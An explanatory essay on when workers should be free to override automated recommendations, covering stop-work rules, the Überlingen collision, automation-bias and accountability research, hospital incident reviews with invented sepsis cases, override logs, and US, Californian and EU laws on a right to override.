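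The commission wanted someone senior at the plant to be involved. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky thought a senior operator should make the decision, because ordinary operators had no training in why the licence limits existed. The final rule, 10 CFR 50.54(y), took this approach. According to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, a licensed senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. A senior operator is on shift, so approval takes little time.

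If the plant can wait for an amendment to its licence, it has to ask the regulator first, because the commission said the emergency rule would not apply in that case. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes a separate procedure in which the regulator can choose not to enforce a requirement, such as one that would force a shutdown without making anyone safer. A hospital could similarly let a nurse override a recommendation alone when the patient can't wait, and require a call otherwise.

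The commission admitted that its proposal was vague about which emergencies would qualify, and asked for comments. To reassure plants, it said it would take enforcement action only if a departure was unreasonable in light of all the circumstances. A cautious operator might still worry that an inspector would later judge a departure unreasonable.

### The authority to stop work

Stop-work authority gives junior people the most freedom to act alone. Many industries use it, and since 2013 a US rule, 30 CFR 250.1930, has required it in offshore oil and gas. Everyone on a platform has the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, and anyone told to stop must comply at once. Only the person with ultimate authority on the platform can decide that work may resume, and the decision must be put in writing.

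Hospitals usually require nurses to explain why they declined to follow an alert, but not why they followed one. For treatments that can do serious harm, a hospital could reverse this by letting any nurse pause the treatment and requiring a physician to record the reason for continuing.

However, workers who have this authority don't always use it. Crew members on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had it in April 2010, when the well blew out and killed 11 of them. According to the presidential commission on the disaster, 46 percent of the crew members surveyed a few weeks earlier thought that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The question covered only reporting, but someone who is afraid to report a hazard is unlikely to feel free to stop work.

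The crew had misread a pressure test and believed the well was sealed, so fear was probably not the main reason nobody stopped the job that evening. Stop-work authority, like any override, depends on someone recognising the danger, and a promise of protection would not have corrected the misreading.

A low number of stoppages is as ambiguous as a low override rate. Employers sometimes reward stoppages to show that they are welcome, but this can encourage trivial ones. Employers would learn more by asking workers about the last time they wanted to stop a job and what they did.

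### Überlingen and the case for restricting overrides

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only air traffic controller on duty was covering two workstations and noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev to descend. Within seconds, the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft instructed the Tupolev to climb and the DHL plane to descend.

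The DHL crew followed their system's instruction to descend. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the system's instruction was to climb, but the crew kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction to descend. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev's crew had two conflicting recommendations and some reason to trust the human one. Controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and the German investigators found that the international rules for such a conflict were incomplete and partly contradictory. They also criticised the Swiss company that managed the airspace for tolerating a single controller at night.

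The devices on the two aircraft coordinate their advice so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Descending might have been safe for the Tupolev if the other aircraft had stayed level. The crew's mistake was fatal because the other crew had instructions to descend too, and the controller couldn't see what either device had advised.

Suppose each of two pilots, independently, goes against the system 5 percent of the time. The aircraft will move in the same direction if exactly one pilot does so, which happens in

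$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 9.5\%$$

of encounters. If both disobey, they still end up apart. A pilot with excellent judgement about their own aircraft can't avoid this problem, because the right move depends on what the other pilot does, and there is no time to ask.

After the accident, the International Civil Aviation Organization tightened its rules. Pilots must follow the system's advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may decline if following it would endanger the aircraft, for instance by flying it into the ground. US rules let a pilot deviate from a controller's instruction in order to follow an advisory, but the pilot must tell the controller as soon as possible. Engineers also made the software better at reversing its advice when one aircraft doesn't comply, which is sensible because pilots won't always follow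 the rules.

Restricting overrides is right when other people are acting on the assumption that the operator will comply and there is no time to warn them. The case for restriction is stronger in aviation because the pilot's collision-avoidance device has information the pilot lacks about what the other aircraft's device has chosen. Hospital alerts rarely meet these conditions. If a nurse declines a blood draw, no one else's safety depends on her having done it, and she can tell the physician. An employer that cites aviation as a reason for strict compliance should be able to say whom an override would endanger.

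### Testing an override before relying on it

Organisations often count the possibility of an override as a safeguard against the machine's errors. How much it is worth depends on several steps, all of which have to work. Suppose an operator notices 70 percent of the machine's serious errors, reaches the person who must approve an override in time in 80 percent of those cases, and gets approval in 90 percent. The system then accepts the override correctly 98 percent of the time. The share of errors that the override stops is

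$$0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.98 \approx 49\%$$

so about half of them get through, although no single step looks terrible. Improving the software to accept every override would raise the result to only 50 percent. Removing the need for approval would raise it to about 69 percent, at the price of more spoiled recommendations.

An organisation can measure most of these numbers in drills. It can simulate a shift with the usual workload, include cases in which the machine is wrong, and count how many the operators catch. Some of the errors should be large, because the ETH students missed those most often. The drill also needs plenty of cases in which the machine is right. Operators who know they are being tested may reject too many recommendations, and a test made up only of errors would make that look like skill.

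The organisation should measure the time from the recommendation to the completed override, including the phone call, both by day and at night. Its drills should also test the people who approve overrides, because more training for nurses won't fix the safeguard if a physician refuses to back a nurse who is right. It should also check what the equipment does after an override, because an infusion pump that restarts by itself or a score that triggers the same order an hour later can undo a good decision.

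Drills can't fully reproduce the fear of blame, because everyone knows that no patient will die and no one will lose a licence. Comparing operators' private judgements with what they do on the job is a better way to check whether that fear affects their decisions.

The evidence an organisation needs depends on what it expects the operator to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when the system fails, catching its individual errors, and working with it so that the two do better than either alone. A hospital that only needs someone to take over when the software crashes can test that by switching the software off. Showing that nurses improve on a working sepsis model requires an audit like the one above. The hospital would have to repeat the audit after each major update, because a new model makes different mistakes from the ones its nurses have learned to catch.

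## Reviewing decisions after an incident

After an incident, a hospital has to judge one decision that ended badly, whereas an audit covers hundreds, most of which ended well. The nurse who made the decision may fear for her job. Her colleagues will see how the hospital treats her and expect the same if they override an alert and turn out to be wrong.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) distinguishes between holding employees accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) and for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Most employers use a mix of the two.

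Critics of outcome accountability say it rewards the lucky and punishes the unlucky. At the hypothetical hospital, the careful nurse overrides 103 alerts on the same evidence each time. She is right to do so, although 8 of those patients do have sepsis. A hospital that opens a review only when a patient comes to harm will find the 8 failures and none of the 95 successes.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly criticizes research on AI advice. In many studies, a person's reliance counts as appropriate if they accepted correct advice and rejected incorrect advice, even though nobody knew at the time whether the advice was correct. The paper proposes asking instead whether the person deferred to the AI when it could be expected to do better than they would.

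Patil and colleagues warn that process accountability can also become a ritual in which employees follow accepted practice and then cite it to excuse bad results. With automated alerts, the accepted practice may be to obey the alert. Reviewers judging the process would then clear every nurse who complied and fault every nurse who didn't, without considering their reasoning.

The evidence for outcome accountability is also better than its critics suggest. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Over ten months, participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable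 for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, those held accountable for their reasoning shared knowledge that was more useful to others.

The tournament scored people on many questions, so good and bad luck had a chance to even out. A hospital could likewise judge a ward's overrides by a year of results, since a single death is much weaker evidence about the nurse's judgement.

### Hindsight bias

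A reviewer who wants to judge only the process still knows how the case ended, and this may lead to hindsight bias. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was easier to predict than it really was.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975 by having people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and the bias remained.

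Moving from 34 to 57 percent multiplies the odds by about 2.6. The same shift would make a reviewer see a patient's 8 percent chance of sepsis as about 18 percent. That is above the nurse's 10 percent threshold for treating, so a sound decision to wait would look like a mistake. The shift might be smaller for sepsis than for a forgotten war, but even a small one would raise 8 percent above the threshold.

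Professional reviewers are also harsher when the harm is worse. In 1991, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney had 112 anaesthetists judge the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers' ratings that the care was appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Psychologists call this outcome bias because the outcome affects how people judge the decision as well as how they estimate the risk.

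Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is therefore not enough. A hospital needs at least some reviewers who don't know it.

### When accountability makes people check

Accountability can frighten people, but experiments on automation bias suggest that it can also make them more careful, so hospitals should not necessarily have as little of it as possible.

Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the kind of simulated flight that several of these experiments used. Students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. An automated aid signalled when they needed to respond and gave instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

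Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.4 of the six events it missed, while students without an aid overlooked 0.2. They also followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Students with the aid thought it was right about 82 percent of the time, when it was right 94 percent of the time, so excessive faith in it doesn't explain these errors well. They still did better overall, handling 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for students without it.

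In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a similar task to test whether accountability would reduce these errors. They made some students accountable for their overall performance, others for the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or their tracking of the target, and one group for nothing. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer automation-bias errors, but accountability for response times or tracking didn't help. Checking only how fast nurses respond to alerts may therefore not improve the accuracy of their decisions.

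The result was less clear with professionals. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew computerised aircraft, making them accountable had no significant effect, perhaps because it is hard to add to the responsibility pilots already feel. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots feel more accountable.

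Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of the wider research explains why accountability often fails. It is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that:

- has views they don't know
- wants accuracy
- cares more about how they decided than about a particular result
- is reasonably well informed
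- has a legitimate reason to ask

In *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock told the journalist Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. People who know what their audience wants tend to drift towards it. People who must defend something they can no longer change put their effort into proving they were right.

A typical incident review risks both problems, because it begins after the decision and a nurse who has read the protocol can guess which decision her managers would have preferred. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with staff at advertising agencies, found that accountability could lead professionals to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. Patil and colleagues point out that most laboratory studies deliberately hid what the evaluators considered good practice,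 so the studies' favourable results for process accountability may not apply to workplaces with firm rules.

A hospital could get closer to Lerner and Tetlock's conditions by announcing that reviewers will regularly ask nurses about a random sample of alerts, both followed and overridden. Nurses would then know in advance that they might have to explain their decisions, but not which answers the reviewers would approve of.

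### Tests with machine advice

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students had to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Some had an aid that was right 80 percent of the time, and others had one that was right 60 percent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students whom the researchers had not made accountable.

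Telling people that they are responsible seems to have less effect. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had people choose job applicants with the help of an AI's recommendations. Participants who were told that the system could make errors checked its advice more thoroughly, but those who were told that they were responsible for the decision did not. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is being prepared to explain what one did. This may explain the result, since people can accept an obligation without expecting anyone to ask them about it.

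Pressure can be helpful. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) found that people made better decisions with AI advice when they were under pressure to perform. Similarly, Liu and Wu's physicians were more accurate when they were reminded of their responsibility at moments of disagreement with the AI.

The participants in these experiments could not lose a licence, so the results are better evidence about how carefully people make decisions than about how they respond to fear of blame. Still, they give a hospital a reason to stop punishing staff for overrides that turn out to be wrong, while holding them accountable for their reasoning. A nurse who expects to be asked for her reasons can prepare by examining the patient. If she expects to be punished whenever she overrides an alert and misses a case, the safest choice for her is to follow the alert.

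### Just culture

Just culture is an attempt to hold people accountable while making it safe to admit mistakes. The psychologist James Reason set out the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He argued that people who expect punishment hide their errors, which prevents their employer from learning from those errors. He also argued that never punishing anyone would lose the workforce's trust.

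Reason's method is a series of questions. Did the person intend the action, and did they intend the harm? Had they taken drugs or alcohol without a medical reason? Did they knowingly break a rule, and if so, could people follow that rule in practice? Would a colleague with similar training have done the same in that situation? Reason took this last question, the substitution test, from Neil Johnston, an aviation safety specialist.

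Many hospitals use a simpler scheme, which the engineer and lawyer David Marx set out in 2001. Human error is a slip, such as misreading a number, and the manager should console the employee. At-risk behaviour is taking a short cut whose danger the employee no longer notices, such as silencing alerts from the corridor, and the manager should coach them. Reckless behaviour is consciously disregarding a serious and unjustified risk, and the manager should discipline them.

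A well-reasoned override that ended badly doesn't fit any of these categories. The nurse who waits at 8 percent hasn't slipped, taken a shortcut or ignored the danger. A review form that offers only these three categories will push reviewers to call her decision an error, so it needs a fourth option for sound decisions with bad results.

Managers often decide which category applies. Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who studies safety, argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that people draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct rather than discover it, so it matters who has the power to draw it. A manager who chose the alert system or set the night staffing has an interest in finding that the nurse was at fault. In later editions, Dekker prefers a restorative approach, in which reviewers ask who was hurt, what they need and whose job it is to meet that need.

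One weakness of the substitution test is that colleagues may share a bad habit. If everyone on a ward silences alerts from the corridor, a nurse who does it will pass the test. The test is still useful in that case, because it shows that disciplining her would leave the habit in place.

Other critics think hospitals have become too reluctant to blame anyone. Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that clinicians who persistently ignore workable safety rules, such as washing their hands, should face penalties. That is reasonable for handwashing, which is nearly always the right thing to do, but it is a poor model for judging clinicians who override a sepsis alert that is wrong seven times in ten.

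Evidence from Denmark suggests that protection from punishment increases reporting. In 2001 the country introduced a confidential system that generally protected air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported themselves. Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the protection.

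Evidence from hospitals is weaker. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight units found more recorded drug errors where nurses had a better relationship with their manager, probably because those nurses were more willing to report errors. This is a correlation among very few units. In 2018 Marc Edwards surveyed American hospitals and found that most had adopted just culture, but there was little sign that it had made their staff less afraid of punishment.

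### An override that ended in harm

In an invented case, a sepsis alert goes off at 2:40 a.m. for a 60-year-old woman in hospital with asthma. The nurse examines her, decides that her treatment explains the readings and doesn't start the sepsis protocol. The nurse plans to check again in an hour, but another patient starts bleeding and she doesn't get back until 5:10. By then the woman is confused and her blood pressure is very low. She has sepsis from pneumonia and survives with permanent kidney damage.

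Reviewers should reconstruct what the nurse could have known at 2:40 and leave out everything later, including the laboratory result that confirmed the infection. The patient was chatting and had no fever. Her heart rate was high, but she had just taken an asthma drug that raises it. Steroids could explain her high white cell count, though they can also hide a fever. The wording of the interview also matters. Patil and colleagues contrast asking people to "justify/defend your views", which invites the self-defence that Tetlock described, with asking them to help the interviewer understand.

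Reviewers should judge a nurse's decision by what was on the screen when she made it. For example, a nurse may doubt an alert that reads "high risk of sepsis" and gives no reasons. If reviewers later learn from the vendor that the model ignores recent drugs, this supports her doubt, but she couldn't have known it. Reviewers also need a saved copy of what the screen showed, because an updated model may score the same patient differently. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* notes that opaque AI makes harmful outcomes harder to investigate, and *Clearing the Fog*, a review of the ethics of AI-based medical devices, found calls for clear procedures for investigating them.

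The nurse had six patients. She rang the physician at 2:45, but he was in the emergency department and didn't call back until 4:00. She had time to examine the woman properly but not to stay with her.

**What a competent colleague would have done.** The hospital gives five nurses from other wards the record up to 2:40. It mixes in other cases, most of which ended well, so that they can't assume this one went wrong. Three of the five say they would have waited. Five is a small panel, however. If exactly half of all competent nurses would have waited, there would still be a 19 percent chance that at least four of the five said they would have treated:

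$$\frac{5 + 1}{32} \approx 19\%$$

A lopsided vote should therefore lead the hospital to ask more nurses before it concludes that she was out of line.

The review finds that the decision to wait was reasonable and that the missed check caused the harm. The nurse missed it because she was dealing with an emergency and nobody could take over. The hospital can fix that by automatically reassigning overdue checks, and it can ask the vendor to display what the model leaves out.

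If she had silenced the alert without seeing the patient, that would be at-risk behaviour, and the reviewers should find out how many others do the same. If she had recorded an examination that never took place, the hospital would have good reason to discipline her.

### A harmful case of following the machine

The same week, the alert goes off for a 75-year-old man with heart failure. The protocol calls for two litres of fluid. The nurse doubts he can tolerate that much but gives it anyway. By morning he is on a ventilator with fluid in his lungs, and tests show he never had sepsis.

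The reviewers ask the same four questions. The nurse saw that his legs were swollen and that he couldn't breathe lying flat, and the chart listed his heart failure. The screen gave the same unexplained warning as in the first case. A physician was at the desk, so she had time to ask. All five panel members, again without knowing the outcome, say they would have spoken to the physician first. If half of competent nurses would have gone ahead without asking, all five would give this answer only about 3 percent of the time.

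On these facts, following the automated recommendation was harder to defend than overriding it. But a review that checked only whether staff had followed the protocol would have cleared the nurse who followed the recommendation and investigated the one who overrode it.

The reviewers still need to know why she didn't ask. She might have forgotten about the heart failure, which would be a slip. Or she might say that the last nurse who questioned an alert got a formal warning. In that case she was complying defensively, and the hospital should look at both her and the manager who gave the warning.

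Neither nurse should answer for the model's design. *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, which discusses chatbots that patients consult, argues that accountability should depend on a person's control and role. By that standard, the vendor and the hospital should explain why the model ignored asthma drugs and why the protocol had no exception for heart failure.

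The hospital can compare cases like these only if reviewers see both. It should therefore review any case that results in harm, whether or not anyone departed from the protocol.

### Override logs

A log of every alert and response can show where a machine makes errors. If the log also recorded nurses' reasons for their responses and the patients' later diagnoses, the hypothetical hospital would learn that the model handles cancer patients badly and could ask the vendor to correct it.

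After a missed case, a manager looking for someone to blame could use the same log against a careful nurse on the cancer ward, because her 160 overrides would look damning.

Some evidence suggests that people follow a machine more when they expect its output to be kept on file. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read 90 chest X-rays several times, with and without results that supposedly came from an AI. For 8 healthy patients, these results wrongly reported an abnormality. The radiologists recommended an unnecessary follow-up scan for these patients 51.4 percent of the time without AI, 80.5 percent when they believed the AI's result would be deleted, and 86.0 percent when they believed it would stay on file.

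The radiologists' fear of being on record could plausibly explain the difference, but the evidence is weak. The analysis covered only five radiologists, and the difference comes to about two of 40 readings. Most of the harm came from the wrong advice, whether or not there was a record. The radiologists also knew they were in a study and that nobody could sue them.

Being watched can also make people less willing to follow recommendations. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that people disregarded AI recommendations because they worried about how relying on them might look, even though this made their results worse. A log could therefore encourage needless overrides among people who want to appear independent.

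The effort of filling in the log matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct errors when a correction took extra effort. If only overrides need a typed reason, the log will favour following the recommendation. It would be fairer to have people choose a reason with a single tap, whether they follow or override.

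Airlines have faced a similar problem with flight data, which can reveal both a badly designed approach to an airport and a pilot's mistake. In many American airlines' monitoring programmes, analysts work without the crew's names. A gatekeeper, often from the pilots' union, can identify the crew and ask them privately what happened. A hospital could adapt this arrangement:

| Who | What they can see | What they may use it for |
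|---|---|---|
| Safety team | All decisions and outcomes, without names | Finding the machine's errors |
| Ward managers | Totals for groups of staff | Planning workload and training |
| Each nurse | Her own decisions and how the patients fared | Improving her judgement |
| Incident reviewers | The decision under review, with similar cases from unnamed colleagues | Judging that decision |
| Gatekeeper | The names behind the records | Asking a nurse privately about a worrying pattern |

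The reviewers get the colleagues' cases so they can see whether the nurse's decision was unusual. They don't get her full override history, because it would be weak evidence of whether she was right that night.

Removing names won't hide much on a small ward, where everyone knows who was working at 2:40 a.m. The safety team can leave out exact times or combine entries from several wards, though the log will then be less detailed. The hospital also needs a written exception for falsified records and for dangerous patterns that continue after the gatekeeper has spoken to the nurse. Before it starts the log, it should tell staff about that exception and warn them that internal rules may not stop a court from demanding the names.

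## Laws on the right to override

A hospital's managers can withdraw its promise not to punish sound overrides, and the promise doesn't bind a court. Nurses' unions have therefore asked lawmakers for a legal right to override. In the case of the nurse who dismissed a sepsis alert at 2:40 a.m. and whose patient was left with kidney damage, a law could settle whether she was allowed to dismiss the alert, whether the hospital may discipline her, or who compensates the patient. Most of the measures below settle only one of these questions.

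| | May the worker override? | May the employer punish it? | Who pays if harm follows? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act (US) | Yes, in a timely manner | No | Existing malpractice law decides | Not passed |
| AB 1979 (California) | Employers must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' judgement | Not covered | Not covered | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| AB 2575 (California) | Yes | Not if the override is the only reason | Developers and hospitals could not escape liability because a clinician failed to override | Vetoed |
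| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | Not mentioned | Other laws decide | Postponed to December 2027 or later |

### The Right to Override Act

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts introduced the *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) in the U.S. Senate in October 2025. Congress has not passed it. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

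The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to a system's output, which can be a prediction, a classification or a recommendation. The system can be a trained model or a set of rules based on clinical guidelines, so a sepsis alert that checks five simple criteria would qualify.

Even this broad definition might not cover Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to give fluids. The software had only flagged possible sepsis, so his employer could argue that he had disobeyed a protocol rather than overridden a machine. Lawmakers could cover such cases by also protecting staff who depart from an order that a machine's output triggered.

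The bill would require employers to let health care professionals override an output "in a timely manner" if, in the professional's judgement at the time, this was appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The words "at the time" should help a nurse who overrides an output and whose patient later turns out to be septic. But the bill doesn't define "timely". A rule that she must phone a physician first might be acceptable if the physician answers within five minutes, but it would be much harder to defend if he took 75 minutes to call back, as in the 2:40 a.m. case.

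The right is also limited to decisions within the professional's scope of practice. If a physician has signed a hospital's sepsis protocol as a standing order, the hospital could argue that a nurse may question the protocol but not cancel it.

Every employer that uses these systems would need a joint committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including members of any union that represents the staff. The committee would meet at least quarterly to advise on policy and suggest improvements, which the employer would have to review but could reject. Nurses could still use the committee to report that an alert is usually wrong, which is easier than arguing about it at the bedside.

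The bill forbids an employer to take an "adverse employment action" against a professional for an override that meets these conditions. Such actions include firing, formal discipline, worse shifts, a poor performance review, denial of a promotion and loss of a physician's right to admit patients.

The ban covers people who make coverage decisions for health insurers, so it could protect naviHealth's care coordinators, who reportedly had to keep patients' stays close to the software's projections. If approving a longer stay counts as an override, an employer could not lawfully punish a coordinator for it.

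Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so the burden of proof matters. For complaints to the Labor Department, the bill uses the burdens of proof from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. A worker has to show that the override contributed to the punishment. The employer has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the worker anyway. The department could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, and ten times that for repeat violations. Workers could also sue.

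**Override data.** The bill would require employers to prohibit the sharing of data on how often an identifiable professional follows or departs from a system's outputs. The ban would also cover data on groups small enough for people to guess who is in them. Employers could still collect the data and use it to study how well the system performs. The bill doesn't define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a ward manager could look up a nurse's override rate in the hospital's own log.

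These limits do not apply in civil, criminal or administrative cases that involve malpractice, negligence or a violation of the law. A patient's lawyer could therefore tell a jury that the careful nurse on the hypothetical cancer ward had overridden 160 alerts. Because the exception covers administrative cases, the data can probably also be used in a hearing about her licence. The exception is useful because the log may be the only evidence of what was on the screen. The log could also help the nurse if it shows that colleagues made the same choice in similar cases.

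Under another clause, nothing in the act protects a professional from a malpractice or negligence claim over an override. The U.S. Senate bill thus gives workers a right to override and protects their jobs, but does not change their liability to patients.

### California's AB 1979

On September 30, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1979, a bill on clinicians' judgement, and vetoed another on the same subject. AB 1979 takes effect on January 1, 2027.

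According to *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sheppard, the main requirement is that health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed provider's ability to exercise independent professional judgement when an AI system informs a patient's care. They also may not use AI to perform clinical functions that require a licence, or to instruct unlicensed staff to perform them.

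Hospitals, health plans and technology companies opposed the bill because they thought its definition of AI could include tools that are already regulated and widely used, according to KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026). For nurses, the definition may be too narrow, because it covers only AI systems and a hospital could argue that an alert with five fixed criteria is not AI. The nurse who has to respond to the alert may not know whether it uses AI.

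What counts as a reasonable step is also uncertain. A hospital whose written policy calls its algorithms only a starting point, as UC Davis described its own, could say it had met its duty. A regulator who read only the policy would not learn about the fear of discipline that Melissa Beebe described.

Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), another law firm's summary, says that the Medical Board of California and other professional boards will enforce AB 1979. These boards know how to judge clinical practice, but they usually discipline clinicians rather than protect them from employers. Azra Bihorac points out in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that the law leaves judgement with the clinician but does not settle what happens when exercising it means resisting a system the institution has bought and encouraged everyone to use.

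A separate law, SB 947, may give workers some protection starting in July 2027. It bars employers from disciplining or firing workers based only on software output and requires a human to corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as personnel files. If a hospital's software rated a nurse as a poor performer because she overrode many alerts, the hospital could not discipline her based on the rating alone, but a supervisor's critical review might count as the other evidence.

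### The vetoed bill

The second bill, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), dealt with punishment and liability directly. As it stood on June 18, it would have banned an employer from retaliating against a worker "based solely on" the worker's override of, or reliance on, a clinical decision support system. It covered workers who provide direct patient care, so it would probably not have helped an insurer's care coordinators. A worker who suffered retaliation could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner.

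California's "solely" test protects workers much less than the test in the federal bill. Suppose a nurse overrides an alert in March, arrives late twice in April and gets a formal warning in May. The hospital could defend the warning under the California wording by showing that lateness was part of the reason, but the federal wording would require it to prove that it would have warned her for lateness alone.

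The bill's author, Liz Ortega, accepted the addition of "solely" in April as part of amendments to address critics' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026). Newsom later gave the resulting "solely based on" standard as one of his reasons for the veto, calling it impractical, according to Holland & Knight.

Newsom's other reason was that the Labor Commissioner has no medical expertise and would have had to rule on clinical standards. He praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to try again. Nonalgorithmic notes that his message did not discuss the bill's liability clause, so his view of the clause is unknown.

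The bill would also have required employers to give workers, on request, a summary of how a system they use generates its outputs and of its known risks and limitations. An earlier version required a full list of the system's inputs, which a nurse could have used to check whether the system had taken a diagnosis of leukaemia into account. By June the legislature had dropped the list and a notice telling workers that they could override the system's outputs.

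### Blaming the clinician who didn't override

The liability clause covered cases in which a system is wrong and the clinician follows it. In an ordinary injury lawsuit, a defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that someone else's later act was a superseding cause, one that broke the link between the defendant's mistake and the harm. The maker of a faulty sepsis model might argue that a nurse caused a patient's injury by failing to override it. AB 2575 would have barred both the developer and the hospital that deployed the system from using this defence.

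The bill would have ruled out the superseding-cause defence, but developers could still have argued about shares of the blame. Suppose a jury thinks the developer was 70 percent at fault and the nurse 30 percent. If the defence were allowed and succeeded, the developer would owe nothing. Under the bill, the developer could still have tried to persuade the jury that the nurse's share should be 70 percent.

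The clause would have reduced the risk that clinicians become what Lawton and colleagues call liability sinks. But it would have made following recommendations safer without changing the risk of overriding them, so on its own it could have slightly increased defensive compliance. The retaliation ban would have had to offset that effect.

In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework that would split liability for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make the customer pay for claims against the vendor. The framework has no legal force.

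### The nurses' case and the hospitals' objections

The California Nurses Association, which sponsored both bills, argued that nurses catch errors that would otherwise reach patients and that employers want machines to overrule the nurses. National Nurses United said in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that AB 2575 would stop companies from scapegoating health workers who used their software. Ortega told the committee that health workers are pressured to defer to AI and then blamed when its recommendations fail.

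Opponents included hospitals, health plans and the California Medical Association, which represents physicians. The bill would have given clinicians legal protection, but it would also have put duties on physicians' practices, because they too buy and deploy software.

In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the coalition objected that the bill would have given health workers "unrestrained authority" to override without review or supervision. It also objected that a hospital could have faced liability for responding to a clinician's error with discipline or peer review, in which colleagues examine a clinician's work. The association's *Bill Tracker* adds that the ban on punishment would have applied even when a patient came to harm.

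The June text doesn't support the strongest version of these claims. It says the ban does not affect a worker's duty to meet the applicable standard of care and stay within their scope of practice. A hospital could therefore have disciplined a nurse for failing to give proper care if she had dismissed an alert without seeing the patient.

The objection is more persuasive as a prediction about how hospitals would behave. A hospital that disciplined such a nurse would have to be ready to prove that it was punishing poor care and not the override. Some managers would decide that this wasn't worth the risk and leave a careless nurse alone. Like staff who comply defensively, they would be making a decision they believe is wrong because it is safer for them.

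Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that the unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for. Newsom vetoed the other two, both of which were meant to protect health workers. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, said there was still work to do on AI in health care and human oversight.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

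The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems classed as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and emergency triage, as well as AI in many medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to decide not to use a system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, in a particular case. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so developers have some room to decide how far to go in meeting them.

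The same article requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, especially when a system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. The requirement may help someone who has stopped checking the system's output, but it doesn't address defensive compliance.

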